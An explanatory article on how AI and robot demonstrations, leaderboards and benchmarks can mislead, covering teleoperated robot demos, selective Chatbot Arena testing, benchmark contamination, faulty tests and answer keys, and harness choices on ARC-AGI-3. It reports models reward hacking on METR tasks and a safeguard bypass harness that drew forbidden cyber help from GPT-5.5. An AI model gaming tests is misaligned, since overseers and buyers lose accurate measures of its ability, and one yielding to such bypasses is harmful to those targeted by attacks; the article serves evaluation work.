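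Electrek's *Tesla Optimus robot takes a suspicious tumble in new demo* (2025) describes an Optimus robot falling over at a Miami event while moving its hands as if to pull off a virtual-reality headset. The gesture strongly suggests that the robot was copying an operator, but does not prove it.

A robot performing in front of a live audience may also be under remote control. Boston Dynamics acknowledged that a person had remotely piloted its Atlas robot on stage in January 2026, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robot Demo vs Reality Tracker (2026)* (2026). Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, by a researcher who spent a year inside a robotics laboratory, describes a conference speaker who asked a humanoid robot for a hug and got one. An operator with a headset was controlling the robot just out of the audience's view.

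Clear labels would help viewers tell whether a robot is acting autonomously, but many videos lack them. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six manufacturers in October 2026. Three, all from the company Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously. One was partly labelled, and the site could not check another. The other five had no statement, which does not mean that someone was steering the robot.

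The company 1X shows how labels can work. When the Wall Street Journal tested its home robot, NEO, in October 2025, a voice told the reporter, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." The reviewer Marques Brownlee noted that 1X had labelled the two scenes in its video in which NEO acted by itself. Bernt Børnich of 1X confirmed that every action marked as AI in the video was fully autonomous. Steering a robot remotely also has a legitimate use, because the recordings become training data.

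Editing is easier to spot. In NYU Tandon's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, the roboticist Ludovic Righetti notes that nearly every shot in one Optimus video lasts two or three seconds. No single shot covers a whole task, which he takes as a sign that the robot probably does it badly. He adds that scientific papers in the field always require uncut footage. The laboratory in Just Tech's account spent months trying to get a robot to open a bottle. When the robot finally succeeded, its movement was jittery and hesitant, and the laboratory used one second of it in the demonstration video.

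A company can also prepare a robot for one particular scene. Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) explains how the company filmed its old robots jumping into molten steel. Its engineers trained a new AI model for the jump, using stunt artists' movements as a reference, and practised with airbags in San Jose. The crew had six batches of steel to get it right. Because Figure published these details, viewers have no reason to take the film as evidence that the robots can handle unfamiliar situations. Without such an account, a viewer cannot tell a rehearsed routine from a general skill. Humanoid.guide's *Robotics Summit Report Flags Humanoid Teleoperation Limits* reports that Chris Matthieu of the camera company RealSense thinks most humanoids on show are either teleoperated or limited to very specific routines.

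### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Selection is easier to measure on a leaderboard, because the scores have known margins of error. On Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400)).

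Leaving ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies were testing many versions in private and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten in the same period, and academic laboratories tested none. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They could not see the scores of other companies' private versions, so their data do not show how much Meta gained from private testing.

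To measure the effect directly, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the site's operator, Arena, that the entries were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap and that the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that can choose which score to publish can use that noise to report a higher one. The standard error was about 11 points, so with the same number of votes, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

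Larger estimates are doubtful. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that simulated testing of ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. These results cannot both be right under the same assumptions, because testing more versions should produce a larger gain. Arena objects that the result depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. The arithmetic supports this objection, since a 100-point gain from the best of ten would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, roughly six times the error in the experiment with identical copies. Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

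Different versions of a model do perform differently, however. Singh and colleagues also entered two variants of a larger model that had looked about equally good in internal tests. Their scores were 38 points apart, with nine other models in between. Arena thinks it is good if private testing helps a company find its best model, which is reasonable as long as the company releases the version that scored highest.

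After users complained, Meta acknowledged that the Llama 4 chatbot on the leaderboard was a version optimised for the leaderboard, The Decoder reports. Maverick, the model without this optimisation, performed significantly worse when Meta submitted it. Developers who chose Llama 4 for its rank got a different model from the one that voters had liked. This is a more serious problem than a score that luck raised by a few points, and more votes would not have fixed it.

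Companies that enter many versions also collect more of the public's prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions meant to resemble those on Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped little on other kinds of task. Arena points out that an AI judge, not human voters, decides the winner on ArenaHard. The experiment therefore shows that the data can help on similar questions, but not how many points it would add on the real leaderboard.

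Arena also denies favouring large companies and says that any provider may test as many versions as Arena's systems can handle. In its reply, it promised to write this into its policy and to mark which models it has retired. If a company tests more than ten versions at once, Arena planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes.

Fresh votes reduce the inflation, but if a model already has 2,000 votes from private testing and these still count, another 2,000 would only halve it. A company that tests exactly ten versions avoids the label, although the best of ten has about three quarters of the inflation of the best of 27. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to go further by publishing the score of every private version and strictly limiting how many a company can test, for example to three at a time. Publishing every score would be the better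 remedy, because readers could then correct for the selection themselves.

### What would make a demonstration informative

Defenders of demonstrations argue that a video proves something is possible and that everyone understands it as advertising. The first point is sound if the recording is honest. The robot did open the bottle, and an engineer choosing a research direction may not need to know more.

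The second point is weaker. A sceptical viewer may assume that the company chose its best take, but cannot know whether it recorded two or two hundred. Jin, Luca and Martin's experiments suggest that people don't allow enough for what others leave out. The law may penalise false advertising, but a clip can mislead without containing a false statement.

An uncut recording that also shows the operators' area would address most concerns about editing and teleoperation. Stating the number of takes would let viewers estimate a success rate. One success in 20 takes suggests a rate of about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%. In a live trial with tasks chosen by outsiders, the company can't rehearse the tasks or leave out failures.

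Figure has tried some of this. In May 2026, it streamed its robots sorting packages for more than 24 hours. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said they had sorted over 30,000 packages with "zero failures", according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. If the robots failed on one package in 10,000, a run of that length would include at least one failure 95% of the time, so a true zero would be impressive. But the claim depends on what Adcock counts as a failure. Adcock also denied that anyone was steering the robots. Bloomberg reported this denial but gave no failure rates or details of how the robots recovered from mistakes, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention*.

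During the same broadcasts, an intern named Aime raced the robots for ten hours (Imperatrice, 2026, *« C'est la dernière fois qu'un humain gagnera »*). ForkLog reports that Aime won by 12,924 packages to 12,732. Figure could have left the defeat out of an edited video. The contest is good evidence of the robots' speed and endurance at this one task, in a workplace that Figure set up.

Figure's test of household chores in September 2026 is more informative about typical performance. The company had its robots tidy toys, make beds and fold towels in 30 homes it rented near San Francisco. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that the homes and objects were new to the robots, but Figure had trained them on the same three chores elsewhere. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot fully completed the chore without any safety intervention. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts,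 or 56%, in a blind evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Without Figure's pretraining on records of human behaviour, the rate was 9%.

Figure's demonstration film shows a robot completing all three chores in a row in an unfamiliar home. If each chore had a 56% chance of success, independently of the others, a robot would complete all three only about 18% of the time. But with 30 homes to film in, Figure would be almost certain to get at least one perfect run. Someone who saw only the film could easily have thought the robot much more reliable than Figure's own numbers show.

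Adcock (2026) also posted four hours of footage from the homes. That averages 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts, which seems too short for putting away 13 to 15 toys, so the footage probably leaves out many attempts. Figure itself chose the chores, ran the trials and counted the successes.

An outside check could be small. Five strangers could each invite the robot home and name a household chore on the spot. The robot would get one attempt at each chore, filmed from start to finish. If it succeeded at all five, that would be good evidence of a success rate above 55% on chores of the kind the strangers chose, since a robot with a lower rate would complete all five less than 5% of the time.

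## Does a high benchmark score show the skill it names?

A developer can run a benchmark once, publish whatever score it gets, and still mislead readers. The questions may have been in the model's training data, the answer key may be wrong, or the model may have found a way to pass without doing the task. Leaks and shortcuts raise a score, but a faulty test can raise or lower it, so readers can't correct for these problems by assuming the model's skill is a little lower than its score.

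### How test questions reach a model

Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, which may include benchmarks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, copied word for word. The Olmo team, which had reported a ZebraLogic score, has since fixed the error.

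Training data can still contain test material after a developer deletes exact copies. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what can remain, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data (text written by other models). A developer might ask a stronger model for thousands of practice problems in the style of a test and get some near copies of real questions. Many developers also train models on public code, which includes human programmers' fixes for the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

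An agent that can search the web may find the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was reasoning through a medical question when it found the answer on the homework site Chegg and immediately adopted it. The agent could find answers online for nearly a quarter of the questions the study used from MedMCQA, a benchmark built from medical exams. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from a similar benchmark.

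### How much a leak adds

Let c be the share of questions that a model answers from memory because they leaked, and a its accuracy on the rest. Then

observed score = c + (1 − c)a.

If a fraction c of a benchmark's questions has leaked, a model that answers all of those correctly and the rest with its true accuracy, a, scores c + (1 − c)a. When c is 40% and a is 50%, the score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. The leak inflates the score by c(1 − a), which is less for a strong model because it would have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway. With the same 40% leak, a model whose true accuracy is 95% gains only two points.

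This helps explain why widespread lookup can have a small effect. On MedMCQA, the agent found the answer to about 24% of the questions. When its search turned up benchmark pages but neither the question's text nor its answer, it was right 84% of the time and wrong 16%. The formula therefore gives an inflation of 0.24 × 0.16, or about four points. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% across their six benchmarks.

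Anthropic's corrections to its own scores were even smaller. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 86.81% to 86.57% after a better filter flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight. Anthropic also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 82.62% to 82.07%, after that model solved five of 11 problems on the second run.

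A model does not necessarily remember what it has seen. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half the questions from six benchmarks, along with worked answers. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after similar training without those questions. In the formula, that gain corresponds to a c of about 14%, although the model had trained on half the questions.

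The number of copies in the training data also matters. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of a model trained without any. At around 100 copies, they jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains disappeared.

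The largest model Schaeffer and colleagues tested had 344 million parameters and almost no mathematical ability, so nearly all of its score came from memory. They warn against applying their thresholds to leading models, in which memory and real skill would interact.

The formula ignores that, in larger models, training on leaked questions can also improve accuracy on questions that did not leak. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on paraphrases of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. In a more realistic experiment, with four paraphrases in every 10,000 training items, accuracy on the half left out of training rose by 10 to 11 points. The researchers call this "shallow generalization" because the model did not improve on a test of similar reasoning built from detective stories.

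That conclusion is less certain than the gain itself, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the detective stories, which may have been too hard for a modest improvement to show. The team also found nothing resembling MuSR in the parts of Olmo's real training data that it searched, so the experiment shows only what such a leak could do.

Some of what one group of researchers counted as contamination looks like ordinary learning. They found a close equivalent in the training data for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from the programming contest site CodeForces. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which a student could meet in any Python course. A model that learned to do this from its training data has that skill, but the benchmark score is misleading if a developer presents it as evidence of general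 programming ability.

### Five ways to look for leaks

The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on a test is to search its training data for text that also appears in the test, such as a run of 13 consecutive words. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, because developers keep the data private. The search also misses paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues took the equivalents of test questions they had found and applied filters that several developers have described. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces equivalents, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the filters together removed 0.6%.

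A tester who can't see the training data can give the model the start of a benchmark question and ask for the rest, or for the official solution. If the model recites a long and distinctive passage, that passage was almost certainly in its training data. If it doesn't, the tester learns little, because the model may have benefited from a paraphrase it can't quote, or may refuse to recite anything.

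The order of a benchmark's questions can also suggest whether a model was trained on them. A model trained on the benchmark file may assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. To check, the tester compares the published order with, say, 99 random shuffles. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order has only a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100. But the tester needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial products don't provide, and the method fails if the developer shuffled the questions before training or the model learned them from scattered web pages.

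A fourth method is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the score falls. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, GSM1k, to check GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. Human writers at the data company Scale AI wrote GSM1k's 1,205 problems without help from any language model.

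The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard, so the team checked this in several ways. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Two older models, trained on data from before GSM8k existed, scored about the same on both sets.

The most affected models scored about eight points lower on the new problems, while leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. If a model scored 70% on the old problems and 62% on the new ones, the formula gives c = (0.70 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 21%. A small drop is harder to interpret because leading models could already solve nearly all such problems, so even a large leak would have added only a point or two to their scores.

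Zhang and colleagues also doubt that leaks explain the whole drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Developers may also have collected similar practice problems, or picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8k. New questions written in the old style can miss the kind of gain that Spiesberger and colleagues found, because training on a benchmark's style would raise scores on both the old and new questions.

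The last method is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cut-off. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination has 30 new questions a year across its two papers. In the results of Wang, Li and colleagues, the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.8% on the 2024 exam and 2.5% on the 2025 exam, which took place after the model's release. The gap could mean that the 2024 questions leaked into Qwen's training data, but it amounts to only two and a half questions and may have been luck. The later exam may also have been harder for weak models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose main training data ends before either exam, scored 4.2% and 0%, while Qwen scored 23.5% and 24.8% after clean training.

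All these methods work less well against someone who wants to hide a leak. Wang, Li and colleagues tested ten statistical detection techniques and found that a short round of reinforcement learning after the contaminated training weakened the signals most of the techniques rely on, while most of the inflated score remained. A held-out test prevents many of these problems if its owner keeps the questions secret.

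### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons.

The benchmark gives a model a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether the model's change works. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in at least 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the report. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function,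 but its tests covered three faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected, which were ones its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the flawed share of the whole benchmark would be 16.4%, still well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5–10%. The selection also favored faults that make models fail, so tests that accept bad solutions would rarely appear in the sample.

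OpenAI looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced details of known fixes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave the exact change after a short hint, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited the fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them to the models, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this and reviewed the published examples by hand. These examples are convincing, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall.

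A leak can also help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6-point rise in the best published score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

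Flawed tasks can lower a score and leaked solutions can raise it, so the two errors can cancel out. If a model could fix 80% of bugs but could not pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, it would score about 67%. Leaked solutions might bring the score back to 80%, but it would match the model's ability only by coincidence.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after its probing found fewer leaks there and no model recited a complete fix. It withdrew the recommendation when its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark is broken too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers put the figure at 249, or 34.1%.

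A model can still pass some tasks that are broken in this sense. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. If all 482 tasks outside the engineers' list were sound and one of these models passed every one, it must also have passed about 105 broken tasks. It may have guessed an unstated requirement, recalled the answer, or benefited from a lax test. The engineers named lax tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither adding 30 points to the score nor subtracting 30 points from it would therefore give the true success rate.

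### Wrong answer keys

Multiple-choice tests also contain errors. Experts reviewed 5,984 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic subjects, and flagged 374 of them, or 6.25%. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analyses that review. The flagged questions appeared much harder than the rest, as one would expect if models were losing marks for correct answers. A difference of a point or two between top-scoring models on such a test could come entirely from the errors.

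Models can help find wrong answer keys. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. The researchers resolved 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all 63. One question asked what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer in the key was that both fall, while the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

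But the method misses many errors. Of 85 errors that experts had already corrected, the models unanimously disagreed with the answer key on only 34. Unanimity is also much less reliable on harder tests. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each question on MedXpertQA, a very difficult medical test, and found that when all eight agreed, they were wrong 79% of the time. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both missed a question about an image, they picked the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. Agreement among models is a good reason for a person to check the key, but not a good reason to change it automatically.

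Wrong keys have one use. A model that often picks the key's wrong answer, when other strong models don't, has probably seen the key.

The scoring software can be wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues found a bug in a popular testing program that made it reject about 30% of MATH's reference solutions. They worked with the program's developers to fix it, and warn that some scores from before August 23, 2025 may be incorrect. Running the official answers through the grader before a test is an easy way to catch such errors.

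### METR's correction for GPT-5.4

Reward hacking can inflate a score even when the questions are new and the answers are right. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a human expert. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives a model six tries at each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating success to task length.

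At METR, software and staff flag runs in which the model may have exploited a loophole. Several people then review those runs and decide whether to change the result. For GPT-5.4, the first results implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about six hours after METR removed successes that came from reward hacking.

Anyone who saw only the first figure would have thought the model could handle tasks twice as long. One reason the figure changed so much is that METR has relatively few very long tasks, so a handful of results can greatly shift the top of the curve. METR warns that it can't reliably estimate above 16 hours with its current tasks.

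Counting a hack as a failure may also be too harsh, because the model might have completed the task honestly if it had found no loophole. Leaving such runs out avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it can remove most of the evidence about long tasks. When METR (2026) tested the later GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimates varied so much with how it counted cheating that it considered none of them robust. Finding a loophole takes skill that might matter to a security researcher, but a time horizon is supposed to measure a different skill.

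### Can rankings survive contamination?

Defenders of public benchmarks sometimes argue that exact scores don't matter, because leaks raise every model's score and the best model still ranks first. Under the formula, this holds if c is the same for every model, since the observed score then rises with true accuracy. Errors in the answer key also do limited harm to a ranking if they lower every model's score by about the same amount.

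But leaks vary between models. Suppose model A can solve 60% of the tasks and has seen none of them, while model B can solve 50%. B will score higher than A if its c is greater than (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 20%. Wang, Li and colleagues produced such a reversal. With clean training, their Qwen model averaged 38.4% and their Llama model 33.3%. When they trained Llama on half the test questions, it scored 40.7%, higher than the clean Qwen.

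A public benchmark can separate a strong model from a weak one, but it does not reliably rank the leading models, which are often only two or three points apart in the tables developers publish at launch. In the GSM1k comparison, scores dropped by between zero and about eight points, so a lead much larger than eight points would have survived, but a smaller one might not have. Even with a correct ranking, a buyer would not know whether the top model fixes 80% of bugs or 60%.

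## Whose test setup should count?

Two testers can give a model the same fresh, correctly graded questions and get very different scores if they choose different harnesses or budgets. GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example, because one organisation ran every test on the same hidden set of 55 games. These are the main rows of the table ARC Prize published, where "reasoning effort" is the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

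| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The two harnesses differ in what Astra can access from earlier turns. In the standard harness, the model sends a move along with any notes for later turns. On the next turn it can read those notes, but not the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that this harness dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters.

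The provider's harness uses OpenAI's own memory features. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, it summarises the older material instead of deleting it, a process OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning stored on OpenAI's servers, so it cannot inspect part of the system it tested.

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. With reasoning set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one. When it solved a game in both harnesses at the same effort setting, it used about half as many tokens in the provider's. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, but this may be luck because ARC Prize ran each setting only once.

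### Comparing 99.9% with 7.8%

OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol got its score in the standard harness, while Astra used one that gave it a better memory. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison without mentioning the different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, still 54.9 points above Sol. The better memory adds the other 37.2 points.

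OpenAI knew how much the test setup mattered for Sol. In July 2026, five weeks before the Astra launch, it had reported that Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games in the standard harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. Sol also used a sixth as many output tokens in the second setup.

That result led to another uneven comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Sol played the public games and Opus 5 played the hidden ones. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the public games as easier, while its current testing policy describes them as harder. With the same harness for both sets, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. If its 38.3% fell by the same proportion on the hidden games, it would score about 22%, below Opus 5.

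In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, but it scored 79% in the standard harness, according to another Mowshowitz post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's model therefore leads when the setups are tailored, while Anthropic's leads in the standard harness. The 8.7-point gap in the standard harness is about five games out of 55, so another run might narrow or reverse it.

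ARC Prize has promised to label the harness for every result, but its results page lists GPT-6.2's 100.00% and GPT-5.6's 7.78% in the same column. A reader could easily repeat the mistake that followed the Astra launch.

### The case for a common setup

ARC Prize wants to measure the model's intelligence without counting the work of the people who built its harness, the software around the model. To show how much a harness can distort a score, ARC Prize released one that gets 100% on every public game by replaying moves recorded from human players. A harness could also contain less obvious help, such as advice about how puzzles of this kind tend to work.

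ARC Prize also tested whether hand-built harnesses carry over to new games. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tried them on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. With one of the harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

ARC Prize concluded that gains on familiar games do not transfer to unfamiliar ones. The example does not fully support that conclusion, because both games were outside the three the researchers had worked on, and the harness still transferred to one of them. The example does show that Opus 4.6 could understand the format of the game where the harness worked and play it well with the right help, so its score of 0% didn't mean it lacked the ability altogether.

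A common setup also has to be fair to models with different designs, which is hard. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the standard harness partly measures how well they perform without it. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If it did, the common setup put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

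The standard setup has also changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to a new version of the prompt, which includes an explicit invitation for models to carry notes forward. A score from before that change isn't strictly comparable with a later one unless ARC Prize reran the older model.

ARC Prize also can't be sure that it is testing a bare model. It gives the models no tools, but acknowledges that a company could be running its own behind the API. It also expects the best harness ideas to end up behind the API. It gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique for prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model.

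### The case for a tailored setup

OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, retain reasoning and use compaction, and any developer can turn on the same settings through the API. A company that plans to use Astra with these settings learns more from its 99.9% score than from the 62.7% it scored in ARC Prize's standard harness, which customers don't use.

The settings also help with other work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction. This matters because customers would learn very little from a harness that raised scores only on ARC-AGI-3.

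François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, has proposed a sensible rule for which test setups should count. He rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every API user, even if they differ between companies, as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

Some cases are harder to classify. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run of Claude Opus 5 with the company's general-purpose toolkit for building agents, and compares the result with the model's official score of 30.16%. ARC Prize keeps the games used for the official score private, so Strands presumably used the public ones. The toolkit may be general, but a result on games that anyone can study beforehand is weak evidence of that.

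A better check is to use unseen games and to separate the effect of the harness from that of the extra computing it uses. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) attempts the second part, using software that improves its own harness as it plays. One version kept its harness fixed, so any progress had to come from more attempts and more computing. Another could revise its memory, and a third could also revise its skills and tools. Letting the harness change clearly helped on ARC-AGI-3, though the games were again the 25 public ones.

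### OpenAI's playbook

In May 2026, OpenAI published advice for outside evaluators that avoids choosing a single winner. It recommends different harnesses for three kinds of claim.

OpenAI wants testers who are checking whether a system can do something to use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably build. To check a claim that one system is better than another, testers should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. They can use one harness for every system or a small set of harnesses fixed in advance. OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as an example because METR tests models with a few reusable harnesses and re-tested the models when it changed its software.

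A claim that safeguards work should be tested with the kind of harness a determined attacker would build. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a way around the safeguards and used Codex to build a harness that reapplied the trick throughout a conversation. The model then gave forbidden help across the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. A tester who typed the same requests into an ordinary chat window might have concluded that the safeguards were sound.

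OpenAI has an interest in this advice. Its models do better with compaction, and it suggests Codex, its own product, as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents. It also asks evaluators to run at least one baseline in Codex when they test OpenAI's models. By July it was telling readers to rely on evaluations that use its recommended settings. But stronger elicitation can make OpenAI's models look more dangerous, which could force the company to delay or restrict a release.

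Bodies with less at stake also support the central idea. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives similar guidance on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that testers score every model's answers by the same rules. How far they should standardise the prompts and settings depends on what they are trying to learn, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do. Testers who adjust a setup in several rounds should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

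OpenAI broke its own rules in its ARC-AGI-3 comparison. A row that lists Astra, Sol and Opus 5 side by side makes a comparison claim, so it needs a shared harness or a clear label. OpenAI supplied only a footnote on Astra's score, saying that its harness "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". OpenAI did not name the settings there or mention that the other scores came from a different harness. Elsewhere in the same launch post, OpenAI used a generic harness to compare companies' models on computer safety, and said it did so for fairness.

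### Budgets

The token budget can change a test's result as much as the harness can. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber test, ten times the tokens improved performance by up to 59%. A tester who stopped at the lower budget would have made no mistake but would have underestimated what an attacker willing to use more tokens could do with the same model.

An older example is OpenAI's o3 model, which ARC Prize tested in December 2024 on 100 hidden puzzles from the first ARC-AGI benchmark. OpenAI directed ARC Prize to test it at two computing budgets, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024). With six samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% for $2,680. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% and used 172 times as much computing, which would have cost about $460,000 at the same prices. Both scores were genuine, but few customers would have paid for the second.

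Spending more doesn't always produce a higher score. In the standard harness, running Astra cost $49,791 with no reasoning and $26,098 at maximum effort, yet it scored 27.5 points higher at maximum effort. One likely explanation is that a model that thinks too little wastes moves, and each extra move requires sending the game's record to the server again.

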